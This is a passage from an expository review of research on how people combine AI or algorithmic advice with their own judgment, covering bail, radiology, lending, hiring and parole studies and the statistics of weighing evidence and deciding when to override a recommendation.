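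Explanations of the AI's advice and statements of its confidence made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same 74 papers and attributes part of the disappointing average result to the design of the experiments. Most gave participants little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. In experiments that provided explanations, people working with the AI tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone if they also learned whether their decisions had been right. Without that feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two. This compares different experiments, so something other than feedback may explain the difference.

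The 2024 analysis covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it mostly predates experiments with chatbots. Its age matters because *Confirmation bias (2025)* points out that the 2022–23 studies on their own showed no overall gain or loss compared with whichever of the human or the AI performed better alone.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed their earlier work with a synthesis of experiments with generative AI, collecting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. The pattern was much the same: the pair did better than the person alone by 0.53 but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Removing experiments with unusual results reduced this loss to 0.20. Pairs did better in experiments that gave the person and the AI different parts of the task, but the researchers treat this as a lead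 for further experiments, not as proof that dividing the work causes the gain.

Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, came with a score for the AI alone. The rest can be used to measure whether AI helped people, but not whether people improved on the AI's results. Another weakness is that AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage. They also had a different company's model re-examine samples, and it found no wrong figures in 30 papers, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than an independent human check. The synthesis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it also lags behind the newest AI systems.

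### When the decision hides the outcome

In the hotel-review experiment, the researchers knew which reviews were fake, so they could score anyone's answer. In court, the right answer is often unknown, because no one can observe whether releasing a detained defendant would have been safe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome, or "label". Refused loans and blocked payments raise the same problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people hope to improve.

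Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and police later rearrest 14 of the 70. An algorithm would also release 70, but it would detain ten of the people the judge released and release ten of those she detained. If five of the ten it would detain were among the 14 rearrested, the algorithm would avoid those five rearrests. Nobody knows how many of the ten it would release in their place would have been rearrested. The algorithm's total would be 9 if none were and 19 if all were. The judge's 14 lies between the two, so these records cannot show whether she or the algorithm chose better.

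*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding (2022)* explains that using the records of released defendants to estimate how similar detained defendants would have behaved can mislead, because judges probably act on information that the data do not contain. For example, a judge who released one of two defendants with identical files may have detained the other because she heard him threaten a witness. The released defendant's good behaviour would then make the detained one look safer than he was.

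Another approach uses differences between judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers (2023)* describes two studies, by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), that used the fact that courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 and removes the ten that the algorithm rates most dangerous, as if they had been detained. The other 80 were all released, so their outcomes are known, and the analyst can compare their rearrests with those of the strict judge's 80. In this comparison, algorithms did better than some judges.

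The comparison is fair to the strict judge only if both judges receive similar defendants. It tests the algorithm in combination with the lenient judge, who has already removed ten people, and it provides no information about defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed filling in some missing outcomes by assuming that cases that several decision-makers consistently rejected would have turned out badly. That may be reasonable in practice, but it assumes that the decision-makers don't all make the same mistake.

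### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues avoided part of the problem by randomising whether the judge received the advice. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a defendant's first hearing whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which allows release without a deposit. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond.

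The judge saw the assessment in a randomly chosen half of cases and decided the rest without it. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests and focuses on new crimes. It counts a decision as wrong if a person released on a signature bond commits a new crime, or if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would not have committed one if released on a signature bond. The records show only the first kind of mistake, because nobody knows what a person required to post cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

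Randomisation lets researchers measure the change in needless bail without knowing how much of it there is. With 1,000 defendants randomly assigned to each group, about the same number in each would be safe, meaning they would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond. Suppose the judge gives signature bonds to 550 safe defendants without the assessment and to 570 with it. The assessment has then reduced needless bail by 20 cases, whether each group contains 700 or 800 safe defendants. This holds only if the assessment affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for instance, the judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behaviour.

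Showing the judge the assessment made no significant difference to needless bail, to new crimes after release on a signature bond, or to the two combined. It raised her agreement with the recommendation by about 5.6 percentage points, though she still departed from it in more than a quarter of cases. A court that measured only agreement would have seen an effect but missed that her decisions were no more accurate.

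No defendants had their bail set by the formula alone, so the researchers could only estimate its accuracy as a range, like the 9 to 19 rearrests in the earlier example. The range was narrow enough to show that relying on the formula alone would have led to needless bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. The researchers found no clear difference between the two in new crimes after release. The formula's overall error rate was clearly higher than the judge's for non-white defendants.

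Across all defendants, the judge was clearly better than the formula if a needless bail order is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime after release. Below that ratio, it was unclear which was better. The formula was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

This result does not show that the judge predicted crime better than the formula, because the recommendation also depends on how much risk the second formula allows, which depends partly on local resources. A county that set a higher threshold for cash bail would get fewer needless bail orders from the same risk scores, but probably more new crimes after release. The fault may therefore lie in the threshold, which is a matter of judgment in the economists' sense, rather than in the prediction.

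The researchers also used Llama 3, an open-source language model that Meta has since replaced, to decide the same cases from the same inputs. Llama 3 too would have required needless bail substantially more often than the judge. A newer model, or one with access to the full case file, might do better or worse.

The trial's results have two limitations. The scoring treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented it. Some defendants pay their bail and go free, so they could still commit the crime. The analysis also uses interim data from about 40% of enrolled cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method, not the trial's final result.

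They used the same data to study in which cases the judge should see the assessment. The best rule they found was to show it only when a defendant had fairly high risk scores for both missing court and committing a new crime, and also had a warning of violence. This rule would have reduced the judge's error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the assessment.

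## Combining an AI suggestion with one's own assessment

In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people adopted only about a third of the correct advice that contradicted them. When the AI suggests a number instead of a yes or no, a reviewer can also move her own estimate part of the way towards it. How far she should move depends on how accurate she and the AI each are, and how much of the same evidence they have both used.

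### How far people move

Researchers measure the movement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a woman guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 pounds, and changes her guess to 152. She has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so her weight of advice is 45%. It would be 0% if she had ignored the advice and 100% if she had adopted it, but a high weight is good only if the advice is good.

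If the advice comes from one randomly chosen person, she should generally split the difference, which is a weight of 50%. According to Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, people typically move only 30–35% of the way. The researchers tested whether people treat an algorithm's advice differently. They showed 202 participants a photograph and the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the man's true weight. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm and the others that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the researchers had averaged 415 earlier guesses, and averaging is a simple algorithm. They ran similar comparisons with other tasks:

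| Task | Weight given to "people" | Weight given to "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 30% | 45% |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 21% | 37% |
| Predicting who would find whom attractive | 26% | 38% |
| Guessing a man's weight, repeated with students | 35% | 50% |

Logg and colleagues call this preference for an algorithm's advice "algorithm appreciation". They asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction result. The researchers expected participants to give human advice 14 points more weight than the algorithm's, but participants gave it about 12 points less.

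People appreciated the algorithm's advice but gave it too little weight. In the first experiment, participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it. They should have moved more than halfway, because the advice was an average of 415 guesses, which is usually much better than one person's guess.

### What changes when people see the algorithm err

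The better-known finding seems to contradict this one. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to forecast how well MBA students had done, using eight facts from each student's application. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which was $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within 5 percentiles of the truth. They made one choice for all ten and could not modify the model's forecasts. Before choosing, some saw how 15 of their own practice forecasts had turned out, some saw 15 of the model's, some saw both, and some saw neither.

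The model was the better choice in all five studies. Human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90–97% larger in a task about airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both the model's and the human's results, 83% saw the model do better, and even they chose it less often than people who had not seen its results. This difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that tested it. Seeing a human forecaster's larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human.

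Both findings can be true because the participants knew different things and faced different choices. Those in *Algorithm appreciation* had read a line or two about the algorithm and had never seen it make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the earlier studies who had not seen the algorithm's results also tended to prefer it. The experiments on appreciation mostly compared an algorithm's advice with other people's, whereas four of the five studies on aversion made participants choose between the algorithm and their own judgment. Someone can trust an algorithm more than a stranger's advice but less than her own judgment.

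Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for an algorithm's advice weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. It was also weaker among national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. They gave the advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Like these professionals, doctors and loan officers who review AI suggestions have experience and opinions of their own, and they also see some of the AI's mistakes.

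### The correct rule for combining evidence

Weight of advice measures how far a reviewer moves from their own estimate toward the AI's, which suggests that the right answer lies between the two. That is reasonable for guesses about a man's weight, but it can be badly wrong for probabilities, because two pieces of evidence that point the same way can justify more confidence than either does alone.

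The correct calculation uses odds. If 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, the odds are 1 to 9. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common it is among patients with the disease than among those without it. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a doctor's examination finding has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the AI's result has a ratio of 6.

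| Evidence | Odds of disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Doctor's only (× 3) | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| AI's only (× 6) | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Both, if independent (× 3 × 6) | 18 to 9 | 67% |
| Both, if the AI's ratio already includes the doctor's evidence (× 6) | 6 to 9 | 40% |

The doctor's finding and the AI's result are independent if, among patients who have the disease, the finding makes the result no more or less likely, and the same is true among patients who don't have it. They might be independent if the doctor examined the patient while the AI analysed a blood test. If the AI had also used the doctor's notes, its ratio of 6 might combine her evidence, worth 3, with new evidence worth 2. Multiplying her 3 by the AI's 6 would then count her evidence twice.

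Suppose the doctor treats patients whose chance of disease is at least 50%. She should treat this patient if the AI's evidence is independent of hers, which puts the chance at 67%, but not if the evidence overlaps completely, which puts it at 40%. The AI displays "40%" in both cases, so she needs to know what evidence it used to choose correctly. Because her own estimate was 25%, her correct weight of advice would be 278% with independent evidence and 100% with complete overlap.

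*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A disease affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, so each flag has a likelihood ratio of 70. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83%, which can justify treatment when neither flag could alone. If the AI only repeated what the doctor had seen, its flag would add no information and the chance would stay at 6.5%.

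### When shared evidence makes help harmful

Economists call the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues, whose paper appeared in February 2026, model how it affects people who receive AI advice. They show that the benefit of seeing the AI's suggestion equals:

value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it

An AI suggestion's effect on a person's decision has two parts, a value and a penalty. The value is how much a perfect reasoner would gain from adding the AI's information to what the person already knows. The penalty reflects how far the person's decision is from the perfect reasoner's. If the penalty is larger than the value, the person would decide better without the AI. An AI can become more accurate without helping the person much if the improvement comes mainly from evidence she already has.

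In the main version of the model, the person and the AI estimate a quantity by averaging clues from a common pool. Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. She knows how reliable she and the AI are, but treats their clues as entirely separate. The model measures the strength of each side's evidence by its precision, which is the inverse of its variance. Her average squared error with the AI is:

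1/T + 2 × overlap × (AI's precision)/T²

T is the sum of the AI's precision, the person's precision and the precision of her prior knowledge. The second term is the loss from the overlap between the AI's clues and the person's, and it is zero if they share none.

Suppose the person's evidence and her background knowledge both have a precision of 1. The best arrangement then changes as the AI becomes more precise:

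| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (67%) | Up to 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (85%) | Up to 1.00 | Never | Above 1.00 |

At 67% overlap, for example, the person's error is 0.50 without an AI. An AI with a precision of 0.3 raises it to 0.51, because she counts so much shared evidence twice. An AI with a precision of 0.9 lowers it to 0.49, which is better than the AI's own error of 0.53. An AI with a precision of 1.3 lowers it to 0.46, but the AI's own error is only 0.43.

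Overlap is low when it is below 50%, and in that range even a weak AI helps. In this example, overlap is high from 75%, and above that no AI, however strong, achieves complementarity. The 75% boundary would be higher if the person were more expert.

Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, using it alone eventually becomes the best choice, but this assumes that people do not learn to use AI better. A perfect reasoner with access to both sets of clues would never do worse than the AI alone, so in this model the AI does better alone only because of the person's mistake. Someone who learned over many cases which evidence she shared with the AI would reduce the penalty, and the AI would have to be stronger before it could replace her. Amin and colleagues leave such learning to future work. Their conclusion also requires the AI to have access to enough clues. If much of the useful evidence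 comes from watching the patient, an AI that works only from records may never reach the threshold.

The person in this model also gives the AI's suggestion as much weight as its accuracy warrants. Real people often give advice too little weight, which may offset the harm from double-counting or add to it.

### The radiology experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how radiologists combine AI predictions with their own assessments in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (working paper, 2023; revised August 2026). They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. The AI was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays but did not use clinical histories.

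For each possible diagnosis, the radiologists estimated its probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some radiologists assessed the same patient in all four experimental conditions, at least two weeks apart. Others assessed 50 patients without the AI and then assessed them again with it. This let the researchers see how a radiologist's estimate for the same patient changed.

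Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. A condition counted as present if the specialists' average was above 50%. This standard may be wrong about some patients, but the main findings were similar when the researchers defined it in other ways.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and an ideal combination of the AI and a radiologist would have scored 0.88. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the specialists' answers, and the radiologists spent about 4% longer on each patient. Clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' answers, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

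Average accuracy did not change because AI help improved some assessments and worsened others. It made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when the AI gave a middling probability or when they were already confident that the condition was absent. A perfect reasoner could not lose accuracy on average in any of these groups of cases, because she would know how much the AI's prediction added to her own evidence.

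Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with two errors. They modelled how a radiologist combines her own odds with the AI's evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

A perfect reasoner would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own assessment (d = 1), and would include in the AI's likelihood ratio only evidence they didn't already have. In the version of the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight (b = 0.26, with d = 0.88) and treated it as independent of their own, ignoring the overlap.

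These errors can cancel out. The doctor in the earlier example thought the patient had a 25% chance of disease, and the AI's evidence had a ratio of 6. With the radiologists' weights, she would move to 38%. That is close to the correct answer of 40% if the AI's ratio already includes her evidence, but far too low if the AI's evidence is independent of hers.

In other cases she would move in the wrong direction. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray leads a radiologist to estimate a 40% chance of a condition that affects 10% of patients. The AI analyses the same X-ray and gives 30%. If the AI usually gives patients with such a shadow a much higher probability, its 30% is reassuring, and the correct answer might be 25%. But if she ignores the overlap, she will treat the 30% as further evidence of disease, because it is well above 10%. With the estimated weights, she would move from 40% to 50%.

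The researchers used their estimates of what a perfect reasoner would conclude to sort assessments by how ignoring the overlap distorts the AI's evidence:

| If the radiologist ignores the overlap, the AI's evidence looks | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the specialists' answer |
|---|---|---|
| No stronger than it is | 25% | 9.5 points closer |
| Stronger than it is | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
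| As if it pointed the other way | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

The large gain in a quarter of assessments almost exactly offsets the smaller losses in the rest. These figures come from a simulated task with an image-reading system that predates current AI, and the radiologists never learned whether their assessments were right. More practice with feedback might have helped them recognise when the AI's evidence was new.

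### Too little trust in the AI, or too much in oneself?

People may underuse advice because they underrate the AI or because they overrate themselves. The weight of advice alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose an AI's estimates are twice as precise as a reviewer's and their errors are independent. She should give the AI's estimate a weight of two-thirds. She will give it a weight of one-half if she believes the AI is only half as precise as it really is, or if she judges the AI correctly but believes she is twice as precise as she really is.

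Dietvorst and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. In their first study, people who had seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 among those who had not. The two groups' confidence in their own forecasts barely differed. Across the studies, lower confidence in the model helped explain why fewer people chose it, while confidence in the human forecaster did not. But most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. In another study, participants who earned a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth were more confident in their own forecasts than those paid under stricter rules. Fewer of them chose the model, although both groups were about equally confident in it.

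Logg and colleagues argue that when studies make people choose between an algorithm's judgment and their own, researchers can mistake overconfidence for distrust of algorithms. Their results support this concern, because people discounted advice from other people even more than advice from an algorithm.

The radiologists seem mainly to have underrated the AI. They gave their own assessments close to the correct weight, but gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it should have had. Moehring said in an interview (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*) that overconfidence explained most of the underuse of AI in a separate experiment with fact-checkers. He suggested that radiologists learn how far to trust their own readings because they spend so much time making them. This is plausible, but the two experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so experience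 may not explain the difference between the two groups.

Reviewers who give an AI's suggestions too little weight because they overrate themselves need to see their own record. If they instead underrate the AI, they need to see its record, though this can backfire, as it did when participants watched the MBA model make mistakes.

A reviewer could not tell from either record how much of the AI's evidence the doctor already has. Moehring suggests training people to combine probabilities, and training AI systems to focus on information that people are not already using. Amin and colleagues also recommend the second approach. In the doctor's case, such an AI would report only its new evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2. She could multiply that by her own ratio of 3 and correctly raise the patient's chance of disease from 10% to 40%. The AI would look less impressive in a test without her,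 because its evidence alone would raise the chance to only 18%.

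## Deciding when to override a recommendation

A judge who sees the recommendation "release" has to follow it or override it, whereas a doctor who sees a probability can move her own estimate part of the way towards it. Overriding a recommendation is likely to improve the decision when the reviewer has relevant information that the AI lacks and interprets it correctly.

A reviewer may have no private information, or may have some that doesn't predict the outcome. A loan officer who thinks an applicant's income looks low is adding nothing new, because the model has already used the income figure. An officer who refuses an applicant for arriving late to a meeting is using information the model lacks, but may be wrong to think that lateness predicts default. A reviewer could in principle also beat the AI by weighing the same inputs better, but studies since Meehl's that compare people with formulas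 give little reason to expect this.

### How strong the information has to be

Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 20%. Its model rates an applicant at 12% and recommends approval, but the loan officer has heard that the applicant's employer is about to close. She should override the recommendation only if this news raises the chance of default above 20%. A 12% chance is odds of 12 to 88, and the bank's limit is odds of 20 to 80, so the news justifies an override only if an employer's closure is more than about 1.8 times as common among similar applicants who default as among those who repay.

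| Model's estimate of default | How many times more common the new fact must be among defaulters |
|---|---|
| 18% | 1.1 |
| 12% | 1.8 |
| 5% | 4.8 |
| 2% | 12.3 |

Modest evidence can justify an override in a close case, but a case that the model rates as clearly safe requires much stronger evidence, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. The calculation assumes that the model is well calibrated and that its estimate doesn't already reflect part of the bad news, as it might if its inputs included the decline of the applicant's industry.

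### Disagreeing about the risk, or about how much to accept

The merchant who allowed payments with a 30% chance of fraud overrode the system without disputing its forecast. Judges can likewise override a risk assessment because they want to detain more or fewer people than its designers did. They may also be influenced by who will be blamed, as Albright found in Kentucky. A count of overrides includes all these cases along with real disagreements about who is dangerous.

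In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) separate how strict a judge is from whether she disagrees with the algorithm about who is riskier. They do this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose an algorithm ranks 100 defendants by risk and recommends releasing the safest 84. A strict judge who releases only the safest 75 overrides nine recommendations, even though she agrees with the ranking. An algorithm told to release 75 people would have chosen the same ones.

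Another judge also releases 75, but she detains 14 of the 84 people the algorithm recommended releasing and releases five of the other 16. She disagrees with the ranking as well as the threshold. Comparing her 75 with the 75 the algorithm ranks safest shows whether her disagreement helped. If 12 of hers would miss court or be rearrested, compared with 10 of the algorithm's, her choices have raised the misconduct rate from 13% to 16%. Her strictness can't explain the difference, because both groups contain 75 people.

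### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova and colleagues applied this method to 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and past arrests, then gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new-arrest risk, about 16% of cases, and some form of release for everyone else.

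Judges read these scores in a report that also contains information the algorithm does not use, including a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address and any concerns raised by a pretrial officer. They usually decide from the report alone, before a video hearing that generally lasts less than five minutes. The law allows them to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so their decisions should be easier to evaluate than prison sentences, which may also be meant to punish.

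The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of recommendations overall. Cases were assigned to judges by shift, which was close to random, and the researchers used this to get around the selective labels problem. For defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, then extended the line to an imaginary judge who released everyone. They repeated this at different scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

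On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. That is about 300 extra missed court dates and new arrests a year. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than releasing the same share of defendants at random, though this figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

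Angelova and colleagues note that releasing every defendant would have produced a lower misconduct rate among those released than the judges achieved, 14.7% instead of 15.9%. But the judges released only 83% of defendants, so about 13 of every 100 defendants went on to miss court or be rearrested. If everyone had been released, nearly 15 would have. Because the number of incidents would rise even as the rate fell, a city would still have to decide whether the extra freedom was worth the additional incidents.

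### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode recommendations about as often as the others. They also did not differ in experience, political party, race, gender or whether they had a law degree. The only difference in background was that former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Differences in performance persisted, so they were not just luck. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of her cases was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

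Both groups of judges used the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those inputs alone, and found that following the predictions would have led to slightly worse decisions than the algorithm's for both groups. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the others did worse than theirs. Most judges would therefore have improved by sticking to their usual pattern, because whatever made them depart from it in particular cases did more harm than good.

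The facts that judges took seriously explain part of the difference between the better and weaker ones. The weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people despite a charge of violence against an adult or a concern raised by a pretrial officer, which both predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones were more likely to give weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less likely to give weight to race.

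Judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Angelova and colleagues studied what judges did after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide, while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that person, and such crimes are rare, so the case provided little information about other defendants. Yet over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. The extra detentions were mainly of people whom the algorithm rated low-risk. The drop disappeared within days, by the fourth shift, so the judges had presumably not learned anything useful about risk.

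The better judges may also have improved outcomes in ways other than prediction. They were 13 points more likely to require supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while the weaker judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. If treatment keeps some people out of trouble, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at spotting who is dangerous. The study treats each decision as release or detention, so it cannot fully separate the effect of treatment from better prediction. This matters to a reviewer because release with treatment may be a better response to worrying information than detention.

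### How far to trust the court evidence

The 90% figure depends heavily on the near-random assignment of judges. Without it, the records would be compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. Near-random assignment raises the lower bound to 87% when the line is extended only as far as the most lenient judge. The result also holds when the researchers count only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. This is reassuring because arrest records depend partly on where police patrol, whereas missed court dates do not. The share of judges who beat the algorithm is much less certain. With a standard error of 6 points, it could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth.

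The evidence for why the judges differed is weaker than the evidence that they differed. In their March review, *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the explanation suggestive because the study covers only 62 judges. The study's researchers also put a judge in the better group unless there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm, so some members of that group may not have beaten it.

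Evidence from other courts points in a similar direction but doesn't confirm the 90% figure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the bail records that Kleinberg and colleagues analysed in 2018, in which judges too often released high-risk people whose current charge was minor and treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained to copy those judges also did better than they did. But Rambachan's later analysis of the same records estimated only that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This estimate is a minimum and measures a different failing, so it doesn't contradict the 90%, but it is a reason not to quote 90% as the share of judges in general who should stop overriding.

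The Wisconsin trial seems harder to reconcile, because the judge there ordered less needless bail than the formula would have. The formula's harsh threshold may explain her advantage, and she may also have been one of the better judges. Angelova and colleagues rule out the effect of the threshold in their own comparison by holding the release rate fixed.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessments have had at most modest effects on what courts do. The Wisconsin study, which had a null result, is the first randomised trial of its kind. An earlier meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted such tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Nearly all the research comes from the United States, and most of the tools are simple points systems, so it provides little evidence of how judges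 would handle advice from a more capable AI. The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that an experienced judge's overrides usually help, but not to estimate what share of overrides help in any other court.

### Managers who hire against the test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied a larger group of reviewers, the hiring managers at 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and told managers to consider the rating but left the choice to them. The study measured success mainly by how long hires stayed. Half of those who had left did so within 99 days, after the firm had paid for several weeks of training.

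The test helped firms hire workers who stayed about 25% longer than those hired before its introduction, after adjusting for differences between locations and periods. To find out whether managers improved on the test, Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired. They calculated an exception rate by dividing the number of exceptions by the most the manager could have made with the same applicants. Suppose ten greens and five yellows apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of eight greens, which makes eight exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have made 30, so the exception rate is 8/30, or 27%. The average rate across the firms was 22%.

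Managers who made more exceptions to the recommendations hired people who left sooner, even compared with managers whose applicants had similar scores. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer. There was also no sign that they had accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers, because in the firms that recorded output per hour, more exceptions did not go with higher productivity.

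The data show who was hired but not who was offered a job, which weakens the finding. A manager whose green applicants all went elsewhere would appear to have made exceptions even though she had no choice. Hoffman and colleagues try to allow for this by comparing managers at the same location, who presumably face similar competition for staff. The finding is also about managers' averages, so managers with poor records may still have made some good exceptions.

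Frequent exceptions were a warning sign in these firms, but among the bail judges the number of overrides was no guide to their quality. An organisation therefore can't identify its weak reviewers by counting overrides unless it has checked that reviewers who override more often get worse results.

### Where lenders knew something extra

Costello and colleagues' slider experiment shows more clearly where private information is useful. A neural network recommended how much credit 428 lenders, all suppliers that let business customers pay later, should give each customer. Lenders were told to use the slider "to incorporate your expertise and private information". Departures from the recommended credit grew by 18% more among lenders with the slider than among those without it.

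Overall, customers of lenders with the slider improved more in both payment and credit scores. The whole gain came from private firms that had neither public financial statements nor a social media account. The slider made no detectable difference for any other group of borrowers when they were sorted by visibility, including private firms with a social media account. This closely fits the test for a useful override. A supplier that has dealt with an obscure customer for years knows things that no database contains, but the machine can find much of the same information once the customer has a public record.

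The slider increased credit risk among customers whom several lenders were competing to supply, but those lenders also won more orders. Their decisions were mistakes by the standard the score was designed for, although a supplier that wants to grow might reasonably accept later payments in return for more sales. The experiment was too short to show whether the extra sales eventually covered the losses.

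A reviewer's aims can also differ from her employer's. In the car-lending experiment by Jansen and colleagues, the machine's advantage over human underwriters was larger at thresholds where the underwriters' aims were more likely to conflict with the lender's. So an override that departs from the model's goal may serve the lender, the customer or only the person making it. In the loan experiment that Arizona State University describes, pushing back against the AI sometimes left both lenders and borrowers better off.

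### When the override itself changes the outcome

Parole officers in Georgia receive a score from 1 to 10 and a recommended supervision level, which they can raise or lower. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 cases close to the line between two levels. Police rearrested 62% of parolees within three years when parole officers followed the recommendation, 55% when they raised the level and 63% when they lowered it. The researchers treat parole officers as randomly assigned and use differences between them to conclude that raising the level reduced reoffending, while lowering it had no significant effect.

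The officers may seem to have done much better than the bail judges only because closer supervision reduces reoffending for almost anyone. If so, they could have chosen parolees at random and still lowered the rearrest rate. Showing that they chose well would require comparing them with an algorithm that gave the same number of people extra supervision, just as Angelova and colleagues compared judges at a fixed release rate. The lenient overrides are more informative in one respect, because if lighter supervision made no difference for those 941 people, officers saved time that they could spend on others. But the lack of a statistically significant difference does not rule out modest harm.

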